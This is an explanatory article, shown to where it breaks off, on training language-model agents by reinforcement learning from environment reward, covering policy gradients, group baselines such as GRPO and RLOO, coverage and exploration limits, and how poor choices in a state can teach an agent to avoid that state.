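# Training language-model agents by reinforcement on environment reward, and how exploration can lock in poor action choices

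## How is a language model trained as an agent from environment reward?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text. Many then train it further as an agent, a system that acts in an environment, such as a game, a web browser or a code repository, and receives the results. They usually do this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program computes a reward for each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make the actions in higher-reward attempts more likely and those in lower-reward attempts less likely.

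The model learns from the rewards its own actions earn rather than from examples of correct actions, so developers can train it on tasks for which no one has written out good solutions, as long as a program can check the result. But an agent that keeps choosing badly in some situation collects low reward there, and it can learn to avoid the situation before it has ever tried the good action available. The outcome of training depends heavily on details of the method that seem minor at first.

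### Acting through text

For example, in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained a language model to play Frozen Lake, a small game on a 4-by-4 grid of ice. Each tile has a 0.2 probability of being a hole, though a safe path to the goal always exists. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and stepping into a hole ends the game.

At each turn a program converts the board to text, both as a list of coordinates and as a grid of characters, and puts it in a prompt with the rules. The model writes a description of the board, some reasoning, a plan, and finally a move (Up, Down, Left or Right) between a pair of tags. A second program extracts the move and passes it to the game. If it finds no valid move, the agent stays where it is and loses half a point. The game returns the new board, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches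 the goal, falls in, or uses up the ten steps that Dilkes and colleagues allowed during training.

Reinforcement learning has standard names for these pieces. The *state* $s$ is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the board. The *action* $a$ is what the agent does in that state. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the model, with parameters $\theta$, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. An *attempt* is one complete run through the task, from start to reward; papers call it a rollout, a trajectory or an episode. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the attempt. Often there is only one reward, given at the end, so the return is the same at every step. *SAPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, describes feedback in tasks like ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, as sparse and delayed, with an outcome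 reward on completion.

Most agents see less of their environment than a Frozen Lake player, who sees the whole board. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the agent types "go south" and reads that it is standing in front of a garden. The rest of the map stays hidden, and the agent could read the same sentence before or after finding a key, when different actions would be right. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The standard fix is to put earlier observations and actions into the prompt and treat that text as the state. This works because the history contains everything the agent has learned about the hidden part of the world. Practical systems shorten the history. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, for example, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) kept a window of the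 most recent states, actions and rewards. Because the state includes the preceding text, two attempts seldom pass through exactly the same state. When people speak of a language model's behavior "in a state", they usually mean its behavior across a class of similar histories.

Two more quantities describe how well things are going. The *state value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return the agent goes on to get from state $s$ if it keeps its present policy. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the average return if it takes action $a$ first and follows its policy after that. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

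$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose an agent stands beside a hole. Half the time it moves Down and falls in, for a return of 0. The other half it moves Right, and from there it reaches the goal in 80 percent of attempts. The state's value is 0.4, so Right has an advantage of +0.4 and Down has an advantage of −0.4. If the agent always moved Right, the state's value would be 0.8. A state's value therefore depends on how the agent acts as well as on the state itself, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the state is bad.

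### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the average reward over attempts. Write $\tau$ for an attempt, $R(\tau)$ for its reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the current policy. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

No one can sum over all possible attempts, so the gradient of $J$ has to take a form that a sample can estimate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard route. Calculus gives $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, and substituting this turns the gradient into an average over attempts:

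$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an attempt is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm makes the product a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the gradients of all the others are zero, and what remains is

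$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it from samples. The method runs some attempts, finds for each one the change in parameters that would make its actions more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. It requires no knowledge of how the environment works internally. The average is over attempts by the policy being trained, so researchers call this *on-policy training*. An action that appears in no attempt adds no term of its own to the estimate.

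Used raw, the formula is noisy. Suppose every attempt at some task earns either 10 or 11. Each sampled action then gets a strong push upward, and the useful information sits in the small difference between the pushes. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward and use $R(\tau)-b$ as the weight. Subtracting it does not change the gradient on average, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

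Any number that does not depend on the sampled action multiplies this zero, so it contributes nothing. For the same reason, trainers can exclude rewards that arrived before an action from that action's weight.

A natural baseline is the state value, since reward minus state value is an estimate of the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate the state value. John Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, and it became the standard method for language models. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note that PPO can require up to four models in memory at once. They also mention a baseline that takes far less computation, the running average of all rewards so far in training, but it doesn't account for whether the present task is easy or hard.

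### Comparing attempts within a group

Group methods get a task-specific baseline without a critic. The trainer samples a *group* of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards.

Ahmadian and colleagues brought one such method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), to language models. The baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the *other* attempts in its group. Leaving out the attempt's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the actions it will weight, so subtracting it still adds zero to the gradient on average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO has been the more influential of the two, partly because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it has no value network and so needs one less set of weights in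 memory.

Take four attempts at one Frozen Lake board, of which one reaches the goal. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each of the three failures. The update raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the successful attempt, with weight 0.75, and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the failed ones, with weight 0.25 each. The methods differ only in scale here:

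| Weight on the tokens of | the successful attempt | each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO's advantages are always the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$ for a group of $k$, so RLOO differs little from subtracting the mean alone. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which matters more because the standard deviation changes from group to group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If only one of the 64 is right, it gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.13, so a rare success gets a large weight.

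If four attempts all earn 0, or all earn 1, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes this point for GRPO and describes collecting samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer, then updating only once the buffer is full. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Such problems can take up much of a run. In *RAGEN*, a study of agents in small games and a simulated web shop, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 attempts from each starting point. A policy with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 16 about 85 percent of the time.

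### What the update includes and what holds it back

The transcript of an agent's attempt contains both tokens that the model wrote and tokens that the environment inserted. Trainers mask the environment's tokens, which means multiplying their terms in the loss (the quantity that the update reduces) by zero. *Search-R1* (2025), which trains a model to write queries to a search engine, masks the retrieved passages in this way. They are masked because the environment's probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, as the derivation above shows. Omitting the mask puts those probabilities back in, and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the model then learns to imitate whatever the search engine returns, which is text it had no influence over.

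*ZeroSearch* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on a model with 3 billion parameters. The average score over seven question-answering datasets was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it. This difference is modest and comes from a single small model, and the scores on two of the seven datasets did not change. The mathematics is a stronger reason for masking than this comparison.

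The usual practice is to give every token the model itself writes in an attempt the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* does this for single answers, and Dilkes and colleagues extend it to whole games, where every token at every step gets an advantage based on the final total. Training therefore discourages a sensible early move in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that ended it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an alternative, process supervision, which requires a separate model that can score each reasoning step.

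**Clipping** limits how far the policy can move on one batch of attempts. Sampling is slow, so trainers often take several update steps on the same batch, and by the later steps the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts. Let $r$ be the current probability of a token divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The clipped objective, which GRPO takes over from PPO, is

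$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once it falls to 0.8 times. Because the cap is relative, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 is pushed up only to 0.6, and one that starts at 0.001 only to 0.0012. Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that clipping does much in practice. When they trained models on human preferences, clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. But their models wrote a single response to each prompt, so the result may not carry over to agents with long attempts.

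**The KL penalty** restrains the policy over the whole run. It subtracts from the objective a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

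The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, because without it the text loses coherence. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$. The penalty does not depend on reward, so it still applies when all the rewards in a group are equal, and there it can only move the policy back toward its initial behavior.

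**Entropy** measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are in a state:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The entropy of four equally likely moves is $\log 4$, about 1.39. If one move has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 0.17, and it approaches zero as the agent comes to act the same way every time. Some trainers add a small entropy bonus to the objective; Wang and colleagues weighted theirs at 0.001. For language models, researchers generally compute entropy over tokens, so a high value does not show that the agent is trying different actions. A model can phrase its reasoning in a hundred ways and still move Down every time. Dilkes and colleagues similarly observe that such an agent explores its environment only indirectly, by exploring the space of tokens. They raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which flattens the probabilities,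 but allowed only the three most probable tokens at each position, which ruled out all the others.

### From GLAM to current agents

Reinforcement learning on language models became widespread through work on human preferences, in which a learned reward model scores each response and the language model does not act in an environment. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to train a language model on reward from an environment instead. Their method, GLAM, used the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 as the policy in a text version of a grid world with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". The prompt held the last three observations and the last two actions. GLAM computed the probability of each command's tokens, normalized the results over the six commands, and sampled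 one, rather than letting the model write freely. PPO then updated the model using a sparse reward for finishing the task.

The agent reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps. A version of the same network in which only the embedding layer was pretrained was still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps. Carta and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model already knew from text. Consistent with this, adding useless commands to the list slowed the other agents down but not the pretrained one.

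Pretraining was not always enough for reinforcement learning to work. In *Reflect-RL*, Zhou, Du and Li (2024) first trained GPT-2 XL, an older and weaker model with 1.56 billion parameters, on example decisions, some of them from GPT-4. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a second, frozen model writing a comment on the situation before each move. On a household task in ALFWorld, the success rate was 0 percent with either the examples or reinforcement learning alone. Combining them raised it to 66 percent, and adding the frozen model's comments raised it to 74 percent. The tests were small (four tasks with 25 runs each), but the jump from zero is unlikely to be noise. The likely explanation is that reward can only strengthen actions the model already takes occasionally. Zhou and colleagues ran into the same problem in a taxi game in which any invalid move ends the attempt. They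 added a reward for picking up the passenger because the model would almost never have earned the one for completing the trip.

By 2026 developers were running the same loop at a much larger scale. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training Xiaomi's model as an agent that reads and edits files and executes commands to resolve real GitHub issues, with unit tests supplying the reward. Training covered about 120,000 environments. *GLM-5* (2026) reports asynchronous training on long interactions. Asynchronous systems continue sampling while the parameters change, so some attempts come from a slightly outdated policy and the training is only approximately on-policy.

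Small experiments are still better for seeing how the update changes behavior, because other researchers can repeat them many times. Dilkes and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with their step-wise version of GRPO in eight runs. On Frozen Lake, its mean reward rose from −0.16 (rewards can be negative because invalid moves are penalized) to 0.57, while an untrained 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.38. On Snake, a game with apples to eat and another snake to avoid, the same method gave erratic results. The average over the eight runs rose from −2.61 to −1.49, but the best run reached 0.45. A small conventional network trained only on Snake scored 4.58, so the game can be learned. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little, so finding a good strategy depended on starting conditions and chance. They did not test this, and they say that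 sharing the reward across all steps is another possible cause.

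## Which states and actions does the agent get to learn from?

In on-policy training, the agent produces its own training data. The trainer chooses the tasks, but every state after the first depends partly on the agent's actions. Each update changes the policy, so the next batch of attempts covers a somewhat different set of states.

### How early choices set visit rates

The probability that an agent follows a given path to a state is the product of the probabilities of each choice it makes and each response from the environment along the way. Suppose a coding agent can read the output of a failing test only if it opens the right file (probability 0.8), finds the test (0.5) and runs it (0.5). It reaches that state in 20 percent of attempts. If training lowers the first probability to 0.08, the visit rate falls to 2 percent. States further along the path also get 90 percent fewer visits,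 even though the agent's behavior in them hasn't changed.

Visit rates matter because they weight the update. Collecting the terms of the policy gradient by state gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the average number of visits to state $s$ per attempt. A good but unusual action therefore counts for little on two grounds, because the agent seldom reaches the state and seldom takes the action there. In 10,000 attempts, an action with probability 0.01 in a state with a visit rate of 0.2 appears about 20 times. At a visit rate of 0.02 it appears about twice. When the agent's own bad choices in a state are what drive the visit rate down, the result is learned avoidance, which the next section derives.

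If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1, any other attempt earns 0, and no baseline is subtracted, only the correct attempts contribute to the policy gradient. Training is then equivalent to supervised training on the attempts the agent got right. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, state this as a theorem and test its consequences on a one-layer transformer that finds paths through a graph of 100 nodes. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitating a fixed set of examples to the new correct paths that the model finds and trains on as it improves. But the variety of its paths also shrank during training, and kept shrinking after the model reached 100 percent accuracy on the training problems.

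### How often a group contains a success

Since a group of failures contributes no update, group methods depend on how often a group contains at least one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, a group of $N$ attempts contains a success with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

The table below gives the chances for an action that wins once in a thousand attempts. The last column assumes a fixed total of 102,400 attempts.

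| Group size | Chance of at least one success | Expected groups with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 102 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 99 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 90 |

A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but a fixed budget allows fewer large groups. These two effects nearly cancel when successes are this rare and spread evenly over the problems, but not when successes are concentrated on a few problems, because most of a large group then goes to finding a second or third success when one would have been enough.

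### The key and the hammer

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested how many successes a run needs. The agent plays a text puzzle in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit from a room. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. Normally the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a small share $\nu$ of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt always produces the word "nothing", so the agent can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

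After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$b(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, this rises from 5 percent to 21, 57 and 87 percent after one, two and three failures. If only one try remains, the key works with probability $0.8(1-b)$ and the hammer with probability $b$, so the hammer is the better choice once $b$ exceeds $0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44. An ideal agent switches to the hammer after the key has failed twice.

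With an ordinary language model, nobody knows exactly how strong its habits are before reinforcement learning begins. To avoid this problem, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 9 million games they had generated. A scripted player in those games switched tools after $k$ failures with probability $b(k)$, and the models copied it closely. After two failures, they chose the hammer with probability 56 percent, compared with 57 percent under the formula. The main model had 10.7 million parameters. Reinforcement learning used GRPO for 200 updates of 512 attempts each, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

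Training worked well when the games had often included timely switching. For a reliable rule, training lowered the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure, when it was still too early to switch, from 22 to 10 percent, and raised the probability of choosing it after two failures from 56 to 77 percent.

They then made switching rare by mixing in a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. After two failures, the games contained a switch in 1 of 23 decisions at the mildest setting and 1 of 23,000 at the most extreme. They trained ten starting models at each of seven settings, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts, for a total of 210 runs. The agent learned to switch on none of the nine pairs of obstacle and tool in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in 19. At the mildest setting, 21 of 30 runs succeeded. None of the 90 runs succeeded at settings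 where the games contained a switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions.

The unsuccessful runs at those rarer settings also reduced the starting model's already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half. This is probably because all attempts in a group face the same chest. If its lock has changed and no attempt uses the hammer, every attempt fails and the group doesn't update the model. The model then learns only from chests with normal locks, where some attempts succeed with the key and others run out of steps, which strengthens its habit of using the key.

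The all-or-nothing pattern can also help an agent learn actions it never sampled. In one run the agent never tried the hammer on one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. Its successes on other obstacles had taught it a general rule, to try the other tool after the usual one fails. So an agent can learn the right action in a state without sampling it there, if it has enough successes in states that the model treats as similar. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that all nine pairs share one mechanism inside the network, but they did not look inside the models to check.

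### Counting successful groups

Which runs succeeded looked like luck, but one number, computed from the starting model, set the odds. Let $q_i$ be the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ switches at the right time and wins, and let the run present each problem $r$ times. The expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big).$$

A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80.

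Several tests separate the effect of this count from that of simpler ones. With the mildest rarity and the same number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, so the total number of attempts can't explain the difference. That many attempts made only 400 groups of 256, and because the lock had changed in about 5 percent of problems, only about 20 of those groups could have contained a winning hammer. Presenting the same 400 problems eight times each raised the result to 10 of 10, so the number of distinct problems doesn't explain it either. Extra update steps alone made no difference, since the result stayed at 6 of 10 when 1,600 problems were spread over four times as many steps.

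At the 1-in-232 setting, no run made the switch with the original number of attempts, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as many. The count predicted 15.1 successes, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted their curve to 400 finished runs, apparently including these, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that about 40 times the original number of attempts would give even odds of success.

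Repetition helped more than the count predicts. With groups of 4 and a fixed number of groups, 6 of ten runs succeeded when the agent saw each problem once, and all 10 succeeded when it saw each problem 32 or 64 times, while the count stayed at about 6. The formula for the count uses the starting model's chance of success, but practice on a problem raises that chance during the run. Restarting lost this progress. When one budget was split into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts, 9, 7, 5 and 3 of the ten seeds, respectively, succeeded at least once. Continuing a failed run worked better, and 21 of 30 such runs went on to succeed. Fresh starting models succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, a difference that could be due to chance, so the erosion in failed runs was at least partly reversible here.

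In 910 runs that repeated seven of the tests under twelve changes of method, counting successful groups predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or problems every time. However, the threshold number of successful groups was two to three times as high with a lower learning rate or a plainer optimizer, and about one and a half times as high with a strong KL penalty. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters.

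The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training method. The fitted curve did not predict well for learning rates or model sizes outside the range it was fitted on. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it won only 60 percent of the normal games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions, and they could not train it on the puzzle. Developers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know the right action in advance. Computing $q$ requires that knowledge, so the count is more useful for explaining why some runs fail than for planning new ones.

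### What theory says about the starting model

*Coverage* is how much probability the starting model already gives to good actions. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy $\pi^\star$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and the probability that the starting model gives it:

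$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Roughly, this is how many responses one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. They prove that any algorithm that works by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\big\}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The second term is there because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. With a maximum reward of 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, it is about 70 billion, so in practice coverage is the limit.

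The bound is on computation. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses can need far fewer reward measurements than $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, even when coverage is poor, but it still has to generate or search through the candidate responses. Ordinary on-policy training explores only by chance, so it needs the full amount of both computation and reward measurements. The proofs assume a simplified model in which only the last layer changes, and they treat the whole response to a prompt as one action.

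That last assumption is a problem for agents. If a good attempt takes ten steps and the starting model is ten times less likely than it should be to take the right one each time, the ratio is 10 at each step but $10^{10}$ for the whole attempt. Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step can replace the whole-attempt ratio with something closer to the single-step ratio, under further assumptions, including that the agent can return to intermediate states. Later sections cover methods that start attempts from chosen states.

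A related result concerns pretraining. The coverage profile in Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), *The Coverage Principle*, is the probability that a response drawn from a good policy $\pi$ is at least $N$ times less likely under the model $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The paper proves that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best, to succeed. For GRPO, some form of coverage is only thought to be necessary. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining quality, is an average over responses, while the coverage profile measures how often the model gives far too little probability to a response. In a graph-reasoning experiment, a model kept getting closer to the data on average while its coverage got worse,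 so a better next-token predictor can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Sharpening or discovery

If an agent can learn only from successes it samples, reinforcement learning may never teach it anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and at large $k$, pass@k approximates the share of problems a model can solve at all. Training that only *sharpens* a model, shifting probability toward solutions it could already produce, should raise pass@1 without changing pass@k at large $k$.

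In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, except that training often made large-$k$ results worse. The trained models did better with one try per problem ($k=1$), but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Because a model with enough tries will guess some answers, they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in one dataset. For 24 of 25, the starting model had produced at least one valid solution. The pattern was similar for programs that had to pass unit tests, which are even harder to guess.

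More recent work mostly supports this for single-answer problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics. On any test set, at most 2.1 percentage points of improvement came from problems that only the trained model could solve, minus those that only the starting model could solve. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in eight tries, five still counted as solved only by the trained model after more sampling and a reading of the solutions. Under tight token limits, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. An unfinished answer earns 0 whatever it contains, so finishing is the first thing a model can learn from a group of attempts. All the main starting models had already learned to reason at length, partly from stronger models'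 outputs, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen what a model already tends to produce. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained three small models either to favor their own likely outputs or to earn task reward. Sharpening alone gave limited gains, and adding task reward gave larger and more stable ones. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. They report that it widened the range of the model's outputs, and that sharpening appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics experiments also started from pretrained models without fine-tuning. The models were pretrained on different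 data, which could explain the conflict, but neither experiment settles it.

The case for discovery is stronger for agents, and Yue and colleagues had suggested multi-turn interaction as a possible way past the limit. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the first one's results, the trained agent solved 81 within 64 attempts and the starting model solved 77. With a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse, at 33.5 percent against 36.3, so its advantage appeared only with more attempts. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model didn't and missed one that it did, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison with supervised training on the same 200 problems is firmer,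 since nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised training.

Other studies report larger effects. *KARL* (2026) reports a search agent whose best score in two attempts beat its starting model's best in sixteen. However, sixteen is far fewer than the hundreds of attempts at which starting models overtook trained ones in mathematics. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found trained agents ahead on four interactive tasks as the number of attempts, $k$, grew.

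Zhu and colleagues also compared single decisions by giving both models the same state. The trained model made the better choice in only 46.8 percent of states in a programming task and 42.8 percent in Frozen Lake. After a deliberately inserted error, it chose well more often than the other model in about two thirds of states. Its advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agent had few turns.

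An agent can solve new problems without making better individual choices on average, partly because it recovers from errors and partly because success probabilities multiply across actions. If a task needs 20 correct actions in a row and the starting model takes each with probability 0.5, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If each probability rises to 0.9, it succeeds 12 percent of the time. This is sharpening at the level of actions, since every correct action was already common, but it produces whole attempts that the starting model would almost never produce.

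Zhu and colleagues' measurements on a set of terminal tasks are consistent with this. The starting model assigned the trained agent's actions only slightly lower probability than its own, with average negative log-probabilities of 12.20 and 10.25 respectively. Yet a whole successful attempt by the trained agent was about $e^{228}$ times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting one. This ratio covers the reasoning text as well as the actions, so part of it reflects wording changes that don't affect the task.

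Because of this multiplication, an agent may succeed only once in a million attempts and almost never see a reward, so it has to learn the parts of the task somewhere easier. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues from earlier experiments that a model can learn to combine skills it already has, so a task may still be learnable even if no attempt has fully succeeded. The hammer runs show the same kind of transfer between obstacles. Outside help can also get training started. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a little guidance from a teacher model added successes to some groups of attempts that had all failed, and pass@256 then improved more consistently than with ordinary training. In each case, reward improved the model only after some attempt had succeeded on that problem or a related one.

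### When slow actions come back late

The agent's training data depends on how long its actions take to run, as well as on which actions it chooses. In asynchronous training, many workers run attempts in parallel and the learner updates the policy as results arrive, so quick actions can contribute more updates than slow ones. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for data-science competitions, where running times can range from under a second to hours. In an early run on a text-classification task, the programs' average running time fell sharply, and the agent settled on logistic regression, a quick method, although slower methods scored slightly better.

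Their explanation is that quick actions get more updates. If action $x$ takes time $\Delta t_x$, the number of samples of it collected in a period $T$ is roughly

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}.$$

If the agent is equally likely to write two programs, one that takes a second to run and one that takes a minute, then by this formula the quick one contributes 60 times as many samples. The remedy, *duration-aware* updating, multiplies each sample's gradient by the time the action took, which cancels the $\Delta t_x$. In practice, this time is divided by the average duration in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large.

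With this change, the agent found slower but better programs that used gradient boosting, scoring 0.67 against 0.62 in the paper's example. The best solutions improved by an average of 3.85 percent over standard PPO. Running times still fell during training, which the paper attributes to good programs often being fast.

The formula overstates the problem for some systems because it assumes that each kind of action gets a fixed share of machine time. If each worker instead finishes one program before starting the next, and the policy stays the same, completed programs eventually arrive in the proportions in which the agent wrote them. Quick programs still finish first, so the policy may move toward them before the slow ones return a result. Time limits do more lasting damage. If the system stops a program before it finishes, the agent never learns how good it was, and reweighting the completed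 samples cannot recover that result.

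## How does choosing badly in a state teach an agent to avoid that state?

A state's *present value*, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return the agent gets from that state under its current policy. Its *best value*, $V^*(s)$, is the average return the agent would get from there if it acted as well as possible. For the Frozen Lake agent beside the hole, the present value was 0.4 and the best value was 0.8, and the gap can be much wider.

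The policy gradient uses the advantage, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$, and both terms measure the expected return if the agent keeps acting as it does now. If the agent acts badly in some state, the action leading there can therefore have a negative advantage, even when a better action in that state would make the visit worthwhile. Training then makes the action leading there less likely, so the agent visits the state less often and has fewer chances to learn the better action.

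Group averages and PPO's critic both estimate how well the current policy performs, so even perfectly accurate estimates would steer the agent away from a state where it chooses badly.

### The door and the room

Suppose an agent stands at a door. If it stays out, it earns 0.5. If it enters, it finds a room with two actions, of which the good one earns 1 and the bad one earns 0. Staying out could stand for submitting a program without testing it, and entering for running the tests and having to act on the results. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent enters and $q$ the chance that it takes the good action once inside. Its average reward is

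$$J = pq + 0.5(1-p).$$

The best policy always enters the room and takes the good action, earning 1. But the room's current value is only $q$, so the advantage of entering is $(1-p)(q-0.5)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 0.5.

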